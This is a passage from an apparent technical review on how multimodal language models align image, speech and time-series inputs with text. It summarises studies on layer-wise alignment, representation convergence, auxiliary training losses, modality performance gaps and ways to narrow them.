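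Both measurements can therefore be correct, but they support only a weak form of alignment. A match for one object token in 50 is far above chance, but it is far from a translation of the image into words. Fan and colleagues' claim that alive tokens cluster around text rests largely on a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture that can distort distances.

### How alignment changes with depth

The early layers of LLaVA-1.5 do little with visual tokens. Fan and colleagues retrained the 7B model so that the visual tokens skipped the first layers. Inserting the tokens at layer 5 raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.3, again because the model located objects better, and inserting them at layer 10 lowered it to 51.3. This fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens at the input most resemble text from the middle layers.

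Later visual processing is harder to remove. Fan and colleagues trained model versions in which either attention or the feed-forward blocks no longer updated the visual tokens. General question answering got only slightly worse, but accuracy at locating objects fell from 54.0 to 50.6 in one version and to 37.2 in the other. Their tables are inconsistent about which change caused the larger loss.

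Gemma 3 shows alignment much earlier. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector that a concept such as "Jupiter" produces at a given layer when it appears as text, then adjusted the pixels of an image until its representation pointed in the same direction. At layer 1, more than half of the resulting images had recognisable features of the intended animal, activity or season. This is good evidence that text and images share some directions from the first layer, but weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because these images were optimised to match the text.

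Convergence also depends on how the model receives the image. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), visual tokens placed in the input sequence gradually moved towards the text representations, while those injected layer by layer stayed apart. Dual encoders have a simpler pattern because their training pulls the final outputs together. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that their last-layer alignment score is within 0.016 of the best score for any pair of layers.

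### Recognising an entity too late

Late alignment can hurt a model's performance on questions that require knowledge about something in a picture. Venhoff and colleagues call answering such questions a two-hop problem, because the model must first work out what the picture shows and then recall a fact about it.

When a text question names its subject, as in "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?", feed-forward blocks in the early layers add facts about the glacier to the vectors at the name's positions. Later layers move the relevant fact to the last position, where the model produces "Argentina". If a photograph replaces the name, the model has to identify the glacier from image patches. If it does this only in its middle layers, the early layers that would have added the facts have already run, and the vectors can't go back through them.

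To test this, Venhoff and colleagues built 15,000 questions from Wikipedia images. Each model first had to name the main entity in the picture, and a question counted only if the model named it correctly. Once a model had answered 1,000 valid questions, the team compared its accuracy with that of its original language model, which was given the entity's name in text. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The team repeated the test with chain-of-thought prompts, which told the models to reason in writing before answering. When the models were given a picture, this reasoning included describing the picture and identifying the entity.

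| Model | Name in text | Picture | Name in text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

The two-hop account predicts that reasoning should help, because once the model has written the entity's name, the name passes through the early layers as ordinary text. Reasoning does help, though LLaVA-1.5-7B is an exception, which Venhoff and colleagues link to its less structured answers. In models built on a finished language model, a drop with pictures could also arise because the text scores come from the language model before multimodal training, which may have made it lose some facts.

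To find the layers involved, the researchers added noise to the name or the picture and estimated which blocks accounted for the change in the answer. In the original language models, early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last position mattered. For pictures, the three LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used early layers.

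Linear probes, trained to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed, gave a matching result. In the LLaVA models, their accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones, while in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL it was high throughout. However, the probes read the token positions of the question, not those of the image, so they show the layer at which information about the object reaches the question. The visual tokens might contain it earlier.

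The intervention used 100 questions per LLaVA model that the original language model got right and the vision-language model got wrong:

1. The researchers gave the original language model the entity's name and saved the outputs of its early feed-forward blocks at that name.
2. They estimated at which position in the vision-language model these outputs would do most to produce the language model's answer.
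3. They inserted the outputs there and let the vision-language model answer again.

This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% for insertion at random positions. The result shows that the missing early-layer outputs matter. It is weaker evidence about timing, because those outputs already contain facts retrieved from the name. The positions were also chosen using the language model's answer, which was correct in all these cases, and this may explain some of the advantage over random positions.

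Back-patching tests timing more directly by copying the model's later representations of the image into earlier layers, so that the model processes them a second time. This should work well if lateness is the only problem, but it corrected just 13% of the errors. The late vectors may be in a format that the early layers can't use. The account of the LLaVA models is plausible, but late recognition is probably only part of the explanation.

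### Whether separately trained models converge

Visual and text representations might also become similar without joint training. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common representation of the world as they grow, whatever kind of data they learn from. Their main evidence was that, on 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, better language models had more nearest neighbours in common with separately trained vision models.

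The best evidence for a version of this hypothesis comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They first showed that larger models can look more similar by chance. Some measures rise with the number of dimensions, and researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deep models more chances of a high one. Their correction shuffles the captions many times and finds the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

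$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for measures with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.28 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.10, for example.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among all inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

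In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that this convergence is global as well as local. Using a measure of which inputs are connected across the whole set, they also found global agreement after calibration. They accept that distances match much less well.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against the hypothesis. With only 1,024 images, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million image-caption pairs and kept *k* at 10, the score for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of same-modality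 models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

The remaining agreement exceeds chance, which would give an expected score of about 0.01 in the small collection and less than 0.000001 in the large one. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they let *k* grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable, so the two modalities do agree on broad categories.

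Short captions could explain the loss of detail, since a text model can't place a car near others in the same pose if the caption omits the pose. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between the image and text representations improved with longer captions but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between images, but only 51% to 58% under a measure that ranks all the distances.

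The link between language models' ability and their alignment with vision models has also weakened. Recent language models were less aligned with DINOv2 than the earlier trend predicted from their scores on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued for two simpler language tests. This comparison varied only the language models, so it doesn't rule out further convergence if vision models also improve.

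Gupta and colleagues compared separately trained versions of CLIP and similar models. They found that a single rotation or reflection, calculated from images alone, roughly maps one model's image embeddings onto another's and does the same for their text embeddings, apart from a constant shift. But these models all learned from image-text pairs, so the result doesn't show that vision and language converge without them.

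The evidence supports shared broad structure but not a common representation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ranking criteria for convergence from weak to strong. Neighbour overlap is among the weakest, while the original hypothesis requires agreement on the strongest. For vision-language models, this suggests that a connector can use similarities that already exist between broad categories, but finer distinctions have to come from joint training.

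### Supervising visual representations in deeper layers

Training on text alone may remove some of those distinctions. Yoon and colleagues found that LLaVA's visual representations became much less similar to the original CLIP features after the early layers. Their method, VIRAL, adds a training term that keeps the visual tokens in a middle layer close to the features of a separate vision model, the teacher:

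$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(P(h_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of the *i*-th visual token after layer 16 of 32, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's feature for the same patch, *P* is a small learned network that converts between the two spaces, and *λ* is the weight of the new term. The teacher is usually DINOv2. The method adds about 3% to training time.

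The table compares models with a CLIP encoder trained with and without this term, but otherwise identically. The first three benchmarks test visual skills such as counting and spatial relations, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

| Language model | CV-Bench 2D | MMVP | What's Up | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 56.8 → 59.7 | 28.2 → 33.3 | 40.1 → 48.6 | 85.7 → 88.3 |
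| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 57.5 → 59.0 | 32.3 → 37.8 | 44.4 → 62.3 | 87.1 → 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 → 60.5 | 33.5 → 36.1 | 59.1 → 63.6 | 85.9 → 84.9 |

VIRAL also made the models more sensitive to the arrangement of image patches. When Yoon and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens, the standard 7B model lost 26 of its 400 correct answers to spatial questions, while the VIRAL version lost 54 of 414. Supervising layer 16 gave the best results on the three visual benchmarks, and supervising layer 20 or later lowered CV-Bench scores below those of the standard model.

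HeRA, a method from Caffagni and colleagues, uses mutual nearest neighbours to rank a language model's attention heads by how well their neighbours agree with DINOv2's, then selects the five worst for training. A contrastive loss trains these heads to give similar outputs for images that DINOv2 considers similar. The loss acts on the text positions, which have already drawn on the image, and doesn't require the heads' vectors to match DINOv2's.

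HeRA raised the average score on five visual benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.6 points for all nine language models tested. The result depends on which heads are supervised. With Qwen2.5-3B, supervising the five worst heads raised the score by 2.4 points, while supervising five random heads lowered it by 0.8. Supervising the ten worst cut the score from 50.5 to 38.9, though the same change did not hurt Qwen3-4B.

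Caffagni and colleagues also compared HeRA with other methods, using Qwen3-8B and a SigLIP 2 encoder. One of them, JARVIS, from *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025), hides parts of the image and trains the language model to predict their features, starting in the first training stage.

| Method | What the extra training term does | Average on visual benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.9 |
| VIRAL | Matches middle-layer visual tokens to the teacher | 54.2 |
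| ROSS | Reconstructs visual features from the last layer | 56.2 |
| CMAR | Matches the overall pattern of similarities (CKA) | 56.9 |
| JARVIS | Predicts features of hidden image parts | 58.7 |
| HeRA | Matches nearest neighbours in five heads | 59.5 |

VIRAL scored 1.7 points below the baseline here but produced gains in Yoon and colleagues' tests. The language model, the encoder and some of the benchmarks differ, so both results can be correct, but VIRAL's benefit evidently depends on the setting. HeRA's lead was reported by its own developers and needs confirmation by others.

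Much of the benefit seems to come from what the teacher adds. HeRA helped little when the teacher was SigLIP 2, which was already the model's encoder, but brought clear gains when the teachers were DINO models. In VIRAL, using CLIP as the teacher raised the MMVP score by 1.1 points, compared with 5.1 for DINOv2, although CLIP helped almost as much as DINOv2 on CV-Bench. These methods bring parts of the language model closer to a vision model instead of moving visual tokens closer to words, so their gains are not evidence that reducing the distance between images and text improves accuracy.

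## Why models answer worse when the same content is not text

To measure the performance gap, researchers ask a model the same *n* questions as text and in another form, and average the differences:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c_i^{\mathrm{text}}-c_i^{\mathrm{other}}\bigr)$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in that form and 0 if it doesn't. Opposite differences cancel out in this average. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave 1,000 reasoning questions to Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts speech. It got 233 right only from text and 107 right only from speech. The gap is 12.6 points, but the form of the question decided the outcome for 34% of the questions.

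### Written words as the cleanest test

Photographs and captions differ in content, so a drop in accuracy between them may reflect missing or ambiguous information. Text printed as an image or read aloud keeps every word, and asking the model for a transcript shows whether it recognized the words.

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in exam questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with generated pictures of what the words name. All 42 models they tested lost accuracy, by 4.2 to 47.4 points. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words instead, so most of the original loss came from difficulty recognising what natural pictures depict. Adding blank images to the full text changed accuracy by at most one point, which rules out the extra tokens from images as the main cause.

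The size of the gap depends on how the team selected questions. They kept only those that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly as text. When they used GPT-5-mini to filter the questions instead, the gap for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points.

A controlled test must also use the same model for speech and text. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) compares commercial voice systems with separate text models, and states that this can't isolate the effect of modality. Finally, the correct answer must depend only on the words. On a test where intonation, pauses or background sounds can affect the answer, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher when given speech than when given text, although answer formatting contributed to the difference.

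### Text turned into pixels

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested GPT-5.2 and six open models on seven benchmarks. For five of these, the researchers printed the questions in black on a white image. The other two used real documents: pages from research papers and screenshots of Wikipedia. The models received the questions in up to five ways:

- as text
- as an image that also contained the instruction
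- as an image with a typed instruction
- as an image with a typed request to transcribe it and then answer
- in two passes, in which the model transcribed the image and then answered from its own transcript

The largest losses were on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Text | Image only | Image, typed instruction | Transcribe and answer | Own transcript |
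|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 55.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |

Two models lost more than 60 points in at least one image condition, and poor reading can't be the reason. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94.8% of the problems from its own transcripts, so it had read them correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the instruction was inside the image and 4.5% when it was typed, though the model had to read the problem from the image both times.

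Sun and colleagues conclude that images make models skip intermediate reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 617 characters when the problems were text and 32 when they were images, which left almost no room for intermediate steps. Pixtral's results suggest that images aren't the only cause. It solved hardly any problems even when they were text, but it solved 75.9% of them from images when asked to transcribe them first.

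In other tests, models also read text in an image correctly but use it differently from typed text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) scored 15 models on how consistently they answered the same question when it was typed and when it was shown as an image. The scores ranged from 6.5 to 90.7 over all questions, and from 6.6 to 90.7 over those that the models had read correctly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models transcribed passages of evidence from images almost perfectly but used them differently from typed passages.

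How well a model reads an image still matters for some material. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8% when given the questions as text, 35.0% when given them as images, and 36.4% when given its own transcripts of the images. Transcribing the questions recovered little of the loss, perhaps because the transcripts garbled formulas.

Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 wrong answers. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They infer that images don't impair knowledge or logic, but similar shares can't show this when the total number of errors changes. If a model makes 100 errors with text and 200 with images, and 40% are factual in both cases, factual errors double from 40 to 80.

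### Natural documents

The gap was much smaller on real documents, and sometimes reversed. All five models tested on research papers did better with page images than with text, and GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images. On Wikipedia pages, five of six models did worse with images, by 3.5 to 14.0 points.

Sun and colleagues suggest that models have seen many real documents in training but few artificial renderings. Changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 38 points, so an image's appearance can matter. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, even though the two models checked misread only 0.9% to 6.1% of its words.

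However, the comparison also changes the task. The document questions mostly require a model to find information in a passage, while the maths problems require several steps of calculation. When the team rendered the Wikipedia passages as plain artificial images, accuracy was on average 5.1 points higher than with text, so artificial rendering is not enough to cause a loss. Real pages also include layout that plain text lacks, which makes them a less strict test of identical content.

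### Training models to reason from images

If models can read the text but skip the reasoning, training should be able to restore it. Sun and colleagues tried this with a method called self-distillation:

1. The model answers training questions as text and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers keep the responses that reach the correct answer.
3. They pair each response with an image of its question and train the model to produce the same response from the image.

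Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its text accuracy stayed at about 94%. Training on MMLU instead also cut the gap between text and image accuracy on GSM8K, from 62.9 to 8.6 points, so the model had learned more than how to handle one type of question.

These results came from adapting only the language model. Adapting only the image encoder raised accuracy to 85.3%, so changing the visual tokens can also lead an unchanged language model to reason.

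A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Training reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's gap between text and image accuracy on MMLU from 7.4 to 0.5 points, mainly because text accuracy fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Image accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

Prompting has narrowed the gap less reliably than training. In Hua and colleagues' test with natural pictures, asking models to reason step by step widened the gap by about 3 points for one Qwen3-VL model and narrowed it by about as much for another. Models trained to reason had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others.

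### The same pattern in speech

*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the team behind the 1,000-question comparison, traced most of the speech gap to one kind of task. In "web of lies" puzzles, each person in a chain says whether the previous person tells the truth, and the model must work out whether the last one does. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 86.8% from text and 52.8% from speech, where guessing gives 50%. Phi-4-Multimodal, another open model, scored 91.6% from text and 50.8% from speech. On three other tasks combined, Qwen2.5-Omni did slightly better from speech.

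Misheard names explain little of why models answer worse when given speech. Replacing every name in the text version with a random string lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by only 3.6 points. Phi-4-Multimodal wrote out its reasoning when it received text, but 97% of its answers to speech were shorter than 30 characters, much like the short answers to images.

The team then told the models to list the people, write down each claim and work through the claims in order. Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on the spoken puzzles rose to 75.2%. But when all four tasks had similarly detailed instructions, accuracy improved more on text than on speech overall. Qwen2.5-Omni's total gap grew from 7.1 to 15.9 points even though its spoken answers improved.

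### Similar representations and equal answers

Other researchers look for the cause in the model's internal vectors. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) connected the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser, to four language models and trained each combination in two ways. The eight resulting models scored about 25 points lower from speech than the original language models did from text. Of that drop, 8.8 points arose because the models became worse at text during training, and 16.5 were the difference between each trained model's text and speech scores.

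At each layer, the team averaged the vectors of a spoken question and of its text version, then computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. Models with more similar representations had smaller gaps. Similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap with LoRA training (R² = 0.75) and 39% with full fine-tuning. However, the data points were snapshots of the same models at different stages of training. Training made the representations more similar and also improved spoken answers, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

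Xiang and colleagues therefore changed the speech vectors directly. Turning the three worst-matched vectors to point the same way as their text counterparts raised accuracy by 1.6 to 5.1 points in three of four models and lowered it by 3.6 points in the fourth. When they matched the vectors' lengths instead, accuracy fell in three of the four. The gains from turning are hard to interpret because the new directions come from the written question and may give the model part of the transcript.

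The case for aligning representations rests on a short argument:

1. In the middle layers, a spoken question has a representation similar to that of its text version.
2. The later layers process similar representations in the same way.
3. The model therefore gives the same answer to both.

In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu and colleagues attack the second premise. They measure similarity with CKA, after matching stretches of speech to text tokens. If *X* and *Y* contain one row per matched token, for speech and text respectively, then

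$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle HKH,\,HLH\rangle_F}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F},\qquad K=XX^\top,\quad L=YY^\top$$

The matrices *K* and *L* contain the dot products between all pairs of tokens within each modality. Multiplying by *H* on both sides is equivalent to subtracting the mean from *X* and *Y* before taking the dot products. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. If each token had only one number, CKA would be the squared correlation. For the values (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0), it is 1²/(2 × 2), or 0.25.

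Even a perfect CKA score doesn't guarantee the same answers for text and speech. Suppose the text vectors for "yes" and "no" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the speech vectors are the other way round. The relation between the two tokens is the same in both modalities, so CKA is 1. But a later layer that maps a large first coordinate to "yes" gets both spoken answers wrong.

Speech and text had similar representations in the middle layers of the open models Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. The researchers then calculated the answer margin at each layer, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. In the last six layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin was 0.14 higher for text than for speech on questions the model got right only from text, and 0.23 higher for speech than for text on questions it got right only from speech.

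The direction of these differences is expected because the team had sorted the questions by whether the final answers were right. The more useful finding is that the two forms can diverge late, after their representations have become similar. This counts against the second premise but doesn't explain the divergence.

Some models, such as Qwen2-Audio, show no clear similarity between speech and text in their middle layers. Qwen2-Audio scored 43.1 points lower on spoken MMLU questions than on written ones, but only 2.2 points lower on the reasoning tasks, so weak alignment doesn't reliably predict the size of the gap.

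Forcing the statistics of speech and text vectors to match can reduce accuracy. Giving Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors the same means and spreads as its text vectors lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 46.8% when done at the input, and to 61.2% when done at the last layer. The model had learned to use speech vectors with their original statistics, much as CLIP had adapted to the gap between its image and text embeddings before researchers shifted them.

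Other evidence shows that similar internal representations do not guarantee equal performance. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that the words of a transcript could be decoded from speech models' internal vectors, but the models did worse with speech than with text.

### Two remedies for speech

One remedy trains the model to respond to speech as it does to text, and another changes what the language model receives. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, took the first approach with TARS, which uses reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to each question, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward for a spoken question is

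$$R = R_{\mathrm{base}} + R_{\mathrm{rep}} + R_{\mathrm{beh}}$$

*R*<sub>base</sub> rewards a correct answer in the right format. *R*<sub>rep</sub> is the cosine similarity, averaged over all layers, between the model's vectors when it answers the spoken question and its vectors when it correctly answers the text version. *R*<sub>beh</sub> uses a separate embedding model to measure how similar the two written responses are in meaning. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of spoken multiple-choice questions.

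| Training | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to reason | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Base reward | 73.2 | 77.1 |
| Base and internal similarity | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| Base and output similarity | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| All three | 79.6 | 76.8 |

Rewarding similar outputs helped both models, but rewarding similar internal vectors did not help Qwen2.5-Omni. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model had already been trained extensively and needed some flexibility in how it processed speech. This fits the evidence that more similar representations do not necessarily produce better answers.

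Much of the improvement had little to do with aligning speech and text. Reinforcement learning on text questions alone raised Phi-4-Multimodal's spoken accuracy to 76.9%, more than the base and internal rewards achieved together. The full method raised spoken accuracy to just above the original language model's text score, but the trained model's own text score had also risen, to 83.6%, so a gap of 4.0 points remained.

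Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, take the second approach. Their model, TextPro-SLM, uses a modified version of Whisper to transcribe the speech. The language model receives the transcript as ordinary text tokens, preceded by a single vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. The team trains the language model to give the answers that its original version gives to the same transcripts.

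Both papers report results on the same two benchmarks for models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The ranges in the last row cover the figures from both.

| System | Exam questions | Elementary science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.5 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni with TARS | 68.0 | 85.7 |
| TextPro-SLM-7B | 66.7 | 85.1 |
| Standard Whisper transcript given to Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 to 67.9 | 80.0 to 84.0 |

The two remedies perform almost equally well, and on the exam questions neither clearly beats transcribing the speech. However, TextPro-SLM keeps information about the voice that a plain transcript loses. It averaged 64.8% on recognising emotion, gender, age and accent, compared with 58.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

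TextPro-SLM's advantage over Qwen2.5-Omni is larger, in points, on difficult questions. Across six ordinary benchmarks, the average gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.7 for TextPro-SLM. On three sets of maths questions that require more reasoning, the gap was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 5.0 for TextPro-SLM. For college maths alone, the gaps were 32.6 and 10.9 points, respectively.

This fits the idea that speech interferes most with long reasoning, but the comparison isn't strictly paired. Cui and colleagues subtract a speech model's score from that of the original text model, Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the 19.7-point gap may therefore be mathematical ability that Qwen2.5-Omni lost while learning to handle other modalities, so it might also score below Qwen2.5-7B when given the same questions as text.

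### Perceiving inputs and combining them

A model may process each input correctly on its own but fail to combine them. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple logic puzzles. Each fact, such as "Erin is friendly", appeared as text, speech or a small diagram, while the rules were always text. Four open models answered 1,000 four-choice questions per condition.

In the most demanding condition, a rule required three facts at once. Average accuracy was 94.6% with all three facts as text, 82.4% as speech and 73.2% as diagrams. With one fact in each modality, it was 52.0%.

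Errors in perceiving single facts can't easily explain such a low score. Suppose that an answer is right only if the model takes in all three facts, and that it misses each one independently. The chance of taking in one fact is then the cube root of the accuracy for that modality, and the expected accuracy with one fact of each kind is

$$\sqrt[3]{0.946\times0.824\times0.732}\approx0.83$$

The measured 52.0% is far below this, so mixing modalities causes a separate loss. The models also recognised individual facts almost perfectly when asked only to identify them. But Phi-4-Multimodal showed almost no loss, scoring 79.1% with mixed facts and 80.0% with diagrams alone, while Qwen2.5-Omni dropped from 87.5% to 49.9%.

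Extra modalities helped when each supplied a different fact that was enough to answer the question. Accuracy then averaged 98.7%, slightly higher than with one such fact given as text. Repeating a single fact in all three modalities lowered accuracy by 5.7 points compared with text alone.

In tests on puzzles with one decisive fact and several distractions, Wang and colleagues found two ways to reduce the losses. One was to spread attention more evenly in Qwen2.5-Omni's first four layers by dividing the attention scores by a number greater than 1 before the softmax. The same change in later layers had little effect, which suggests that the early layers weight the modalities badly.

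The other was to have the model list all the facts and then reason from the list, which substantially improved all three models tested. They take this as evidence that models struggle to recognise and reason in a single step. But the list also converts every fact into text, as the two-pass transcripts did for printed maths problems, so the gain could equally come from reasoning over words instead of visual and speech vectors.

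## Numerical series as digits, pictures or discrete codes

Turning pictures or speech into text often helps a model reason about them. Developers can similarly write out a numerical series as digits, plot it or convert it into discrete codes. These methods need no signal encoder, but each loses or obscures part of the series.

### Digits and uneven tokens

Language models learn digits from text, so they can read a typed series without further training. Many tokenisers make this harder because they build their vocabulary from character strings that are common in text, and these strings don't follow place value. *Temporal Tokenization Strategies for Event Sequence Modeling with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 0.076, which can be split into "0", ".", "07" and "6". If the same tokeniser splits 0.761 into "0", "." and "761", the first piece after the decimal point counts hundredths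 in one number and thousandths in the other, and the model has to infer which from the length of the piece.

LLMTime, a forecasting method that Gruver and colleagues published in 2023, puts a space between digits so that each becomes its own token. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format. The format fixes the number of decimals, drops the decimal point and separates readings with commas. With two decimals, the series 1.0, 20, 0.33 becomes "1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3". Tokenisers that already split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 4's, don't need the spaces.

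Spacing makes the tokens regular, but similar numbers can still get very different tokens. The readings 1.99 and 2.00 become "1 9 9" and "2 0 0", which differ in every digit, while 1.00 and 9.00 differ in only one. The format also drops digits beyond the chosen precision, so 0.331 and 0.334 both become "0 3 3".

Training can make up for much of this. In *TSAQA*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about series written as text, mostly 32 to 256 readings long. Llama-3.1-8B answered 44.9% correctly without special training and 85.3% after instruction tuning on similar questions. *Beyond Tokenization* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3.2 reading digits with a much smaller model that has a signal encoder. The small model's squared error at filling in missing values was about a quarter of DeepSeek's, which the paper attributes to the digits. The *TSAQA* result weakens that conclusion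 because DeepSeek had no training on the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

### The length of a typed series

Long recordings are a more stubborn problem. Parker, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *TsLLM*, put the cost of digits at four to eight tokens per reading, including separators. One of their heart traces has 12 leads and lasts 10 seconds, with 100 readings per second:

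$$12\times 10\times 100 = 12{,}000\ \text{readings},\qquad 12{,}000\times 7 = 84{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

At the same rate, the 30,000 readings in one of ECG-LLM's five-second traces would take 210,000 tokens, or 700 times as many positions as the 300 vectors its encoder produces. Attention compares positions in pairs, so it would compute about 490,000 times as many scores.

Some models accept inputs of this length but may still handle them poorly. In *KairosVL*, Si, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that models given long typed series often copied large parts of the data into their reasoning, and some responses hit the output limit.

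### Plots, resolution and scale

The number of tokens a plot takes depends on the size of the image, not the number of readings. Using GPT-4o, Si and colleagues found that digits took five to eight tokens per reading, while an image of 5,400 by 1,800 pixels took about 1,400 tokens. At these rates, a plot takes fewer tokens than digits for any series of more than about 280 readings, and it would take a sixtieth as many for the heart trace.

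Using fewer tokens loses detail. An image of that size has 9.7 million pixels, so each token represents almost 7,000 of them. When a series of 12,000 readings is drawn across the full width of the image, each column of pixels holds two or three readings.

The resolution of the vertical axis is another limit. Si and colleagues note that models may fail to distinguish 150.1 from 150.01 on a scale from 100 to 200. Even if the axis filled the full height of 1,800 pixels, the two values would be only 1.6 pixels apart. A single outlier that stretched the axis to run from 0 to 10,000 would squeeze all variation between 0 and 100 into 18 pixels. KairosVL, the vision-language model that Si and colleagues trained on plots, also made errors in time, sometimes reporting a neighbouring tick on the time axis instead of the exact moment.

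Higher-resolution plots don't necessarily improve accuracy. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared plots at five resolutions, from 10 to 400 pixels per inch, in *TSRBench*, a collection of 4,125 questions about time series. Accuracy was highest at 100 pixels per inch and fell at both higher and lower resolutions. Low resolution reduced accuracy less when the models also received the readings as digits.

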